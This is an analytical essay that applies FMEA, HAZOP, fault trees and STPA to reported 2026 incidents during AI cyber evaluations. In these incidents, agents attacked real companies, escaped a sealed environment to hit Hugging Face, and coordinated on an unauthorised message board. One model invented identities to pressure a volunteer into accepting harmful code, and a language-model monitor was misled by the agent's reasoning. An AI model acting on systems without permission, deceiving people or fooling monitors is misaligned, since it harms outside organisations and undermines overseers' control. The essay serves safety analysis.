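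Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another organisation's systems, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three organisations' systems in May, and says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real (The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026)). *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a model that wrongly identified a real website as its fictional target.

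Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the other companies' disclosures to one test scenario, in which the target's made-up name matched a real internet domain. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in the same way, but Anthropic's other three incidents came from different scenarios.

Two more incidents that summer did not involve Irregular. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board.

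The other incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had given agents internet access to make its tests realistic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI has since decided that its testers must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

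### Four techniques on one test

A simplified test is enough to try out four of the techniques. An evaluator puts an agent and a practice machine on a network with a setting that blocks outside traffic, tells the agent it has no internet access, and leaves it to work for a day. Nobody reads the logs until the run is over. The loss to prevent is harm to an organisation outside the test.

Anyone writing these entries now knows what went wrong. The exercise can therefore show where the problem fits in each technique, but not whether a team would have noticed it beforehand.

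| Technique | Entry | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Network isolation lets traffic out, so the agent can reach outside systems | Test the isolation before every run |
| HAZOP | The agent acts on a destination *other than* the practice machine | List the permitted targets; check that the agent can solve the task |
| Fault tree | A route out is open AND the agent acts on an outside system | Add a second barrier |
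| STPA | The agent acts while its belief about its surroundings is false | Correct the prompt; stop the run if the agent reaches the internet |

The FMEA row points to the easiest remedy, which is to check the setting, but it doesn't explain why an agent would use the open route. An FMEA of AISI's test would have no such row, because the internet connection worked as intended and no part had failed.

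The HAZOP row also covers AISI's test, because it concerns where the agent goes, not whether the network is faulty. Asking for causes would also identify the circumstances that sent agents elsewhere. A real company may share the fictional target's name, or the practice machine may be out of reach, as it was after the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. Even before looking for causes, a HAZOP team would have found a more basic problem, since "other than" needs a stated intention to deviate from and none of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack. However, the row does not show that several causes may have to occur together.

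The fault tree does show this. Let T be "the agent harms an outside system", R "a route out is open" and A "the agent acts on an outside system within reach". Then

T = RA.

The evaluator has done nothing to secure the agent's restraint, which looks like a second barrier alongside the closed network. The agent's task is to break into systems, the prompt sets no limits, and the usual filters are off. A cautious analyst would therefore treat A as present from the start, like the oxygen in the Apollo 1 cabin, so T = R. One open route is then enough to cause the loss, and reaching this conclusion requires no probability estimates. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise acknowledges that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense".

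The tree becomes more useful when the analyst asks how a route could come to be open. Somebody may misconfigure the network (C), somebody may open it deliberately (D), or the agent may break through (E). These correspond to the incidents at Irregular, AISI and OpenAI. If the evaluator also adds a monitor that can halt the run, and M stands for its failure to do so in time, then

T = AM(C + D + E).

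Checking the configuration removes only C, while a working monitor protects against all three.

A and M can share a cause, though. Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors, a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well as the agent. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when its input included the agent's written reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

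STPA considers the agent's process model, meaning its beliefs about the system it acts on. In this test, the evaluator made that model wrong by stating that there was no internet access. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to give an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment. An instruction still applies if the network setting is wrong.

But the unsafe control action in the table is too narrow, because Opus 4.7 was mostly right about its surroundings. When researchers interrupted its run to ask whether the target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time. It was wrong about having permission. Anthropic reran the model from the record with different evidence added:

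| Evidence added | Reruns in which the model acted on the real target |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | About 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note to the agent prohibiting access | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns for each version. If that is the number, the true rate behind the observed 0% could be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. Even so, the result suggests a better entry, "the agent acts on a system it has no permission to touch", which applies whatever the agent believes. That wording also covers Mythos 5, whose stated belief may not have driven its actions.

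A full STPA table would also have a row for the stop command. Asking what happens if that command is missing or has no effect could have exposed the fault that kept the early version of Opus 4.6 running after it had tried to give up. The four entries in the exercise would not have revealed it.

### What people knew beforehand

In the terms that Benjamin and colleagues used for rockets, the open route was an underappreciated risk rather than an unknown one. Evaluators had meant to seal the networks, so they must have seen some danger in leaving them open. Irregular normally checked that its fictional company names did not belong to anyone, but missed this one. AISI had considered the risk of internet access and accepted it for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

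Anthropic had strengthened its own defences in the spring of 2026 by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic writes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The STPA of an imaginary AI company had a similar gap, since none of its three controllers was an outside testing firm.

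There were also warnings about how agents behave. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described an agent that had made unrequested changes to a computer until it no longer worked. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, described milder misbehavior. Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. All of these warnings came before the incidents were discovered in July, but some may have come after the earliest incident, in January.

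A weaker signal came from the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual behaviour. Nobody could have predicted the incident from such a small difference, but an analyst could have asked what the exercises were meant to prevent before agreeing to drop them.

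Many of the separate causes were familiar, and the danger came from their combination, as with the oxygen tank on Apollo 13. Nobody seems to have anticipated that combination. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. AISI had not expected agents to use the internet to deceive real people, or to leave instructions online that agents in other runs then found and used.

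This judgement relies mostly on what the organisations chose to quote from their own earlier documents. Companies may also prefer to describe an incident as a worse case of a known problem than admit that their models have failed in a new way. A fairer test would be to give the 2025 documents to analysts who had not heard of the incidents, as EPRI did with its hidden accident, but few suitable analysts are still unaware of them.

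### What a first failure adds to the data

The same few incidents produce very different rates, depending on what one counts.

| Runs or transcripts counted | Number with harmful or unauthorised action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's widest search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's tests, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
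| AISI's tests, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's simulated repeat, Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | 4 in 5 |

The figure in the second row is useless as a risk estimate because many of the 481 million transcripts come from work in which an agent had no reason to attack anything. The figure in the last row is probably too high for ordinary tests because Anthropic used an automated auditor that adapted each run to provoke bad behaviour. Those runs were also simulated, as some of the agents concluded.

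It helps to split the risk in the same way as the fault tree:

chance of an incident = chance that a route is open × chance that the agent then acts on an outside system.

AISI left the route open in every run, so its tests measure the second factor directly. The estimate for Mythos 5 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run in 35, which gives an interval from under 0.1% to 15%. The other five models had none in a combined 44 runs, so their pooled rate could be as high as about 7%. These ranges are too narrow because they assume independent runs, and some agents used what others had left behind. They apply to one hard and sometimes misconfigured task, with the filters off.

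The first factor is much harder to estimate. The incidents that four companies reported at Irregular can't be counted as four independent failures of isolation, because one mistake in a shared test can affect every customer. Nobody has published how many test environments were sealed properly. The count should also include evaluators who searched and found nothing. METR (2026), for instance, reported after a first scan that it had no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its own evaluations.

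Google and Meta did not say how many runs they had searched. Google's three cases would mean a rate of 1 in 1,000 if they came from 3,000 runs, or 1 in a million if they came from 3 million. The disclosure therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Irregular put the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but did not give the counts behind that figure.

A project with many runs can have a high chance of an incident even when the rate per run is low. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If each run has a 1 in 23,500 chance of an incident, a developer that makes 5,000 independent runs has about a 19% chance of at least one.

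The number of incidents is also uncertain. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's widest search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is somewhat reassuring. But Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a simpler scan, and Claude may accept the same bad arguments that the agent did.

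In Anthropic's simulated repeat, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, against 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may be better at recognising a test. If recognition explains the improvement, the lower figures are weak evidence of what the models would do on the real internet.

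Evaluators can already use the incidents to compare safeguards, as Anthropic did when it added a prohibition to the Opus 4.7 record. They can replay the moment before an agent went wrong, change one thing and count how often the agent still proceeds. They do not need to know how often such moments arise, but they have to repeat the comparison for each new model.
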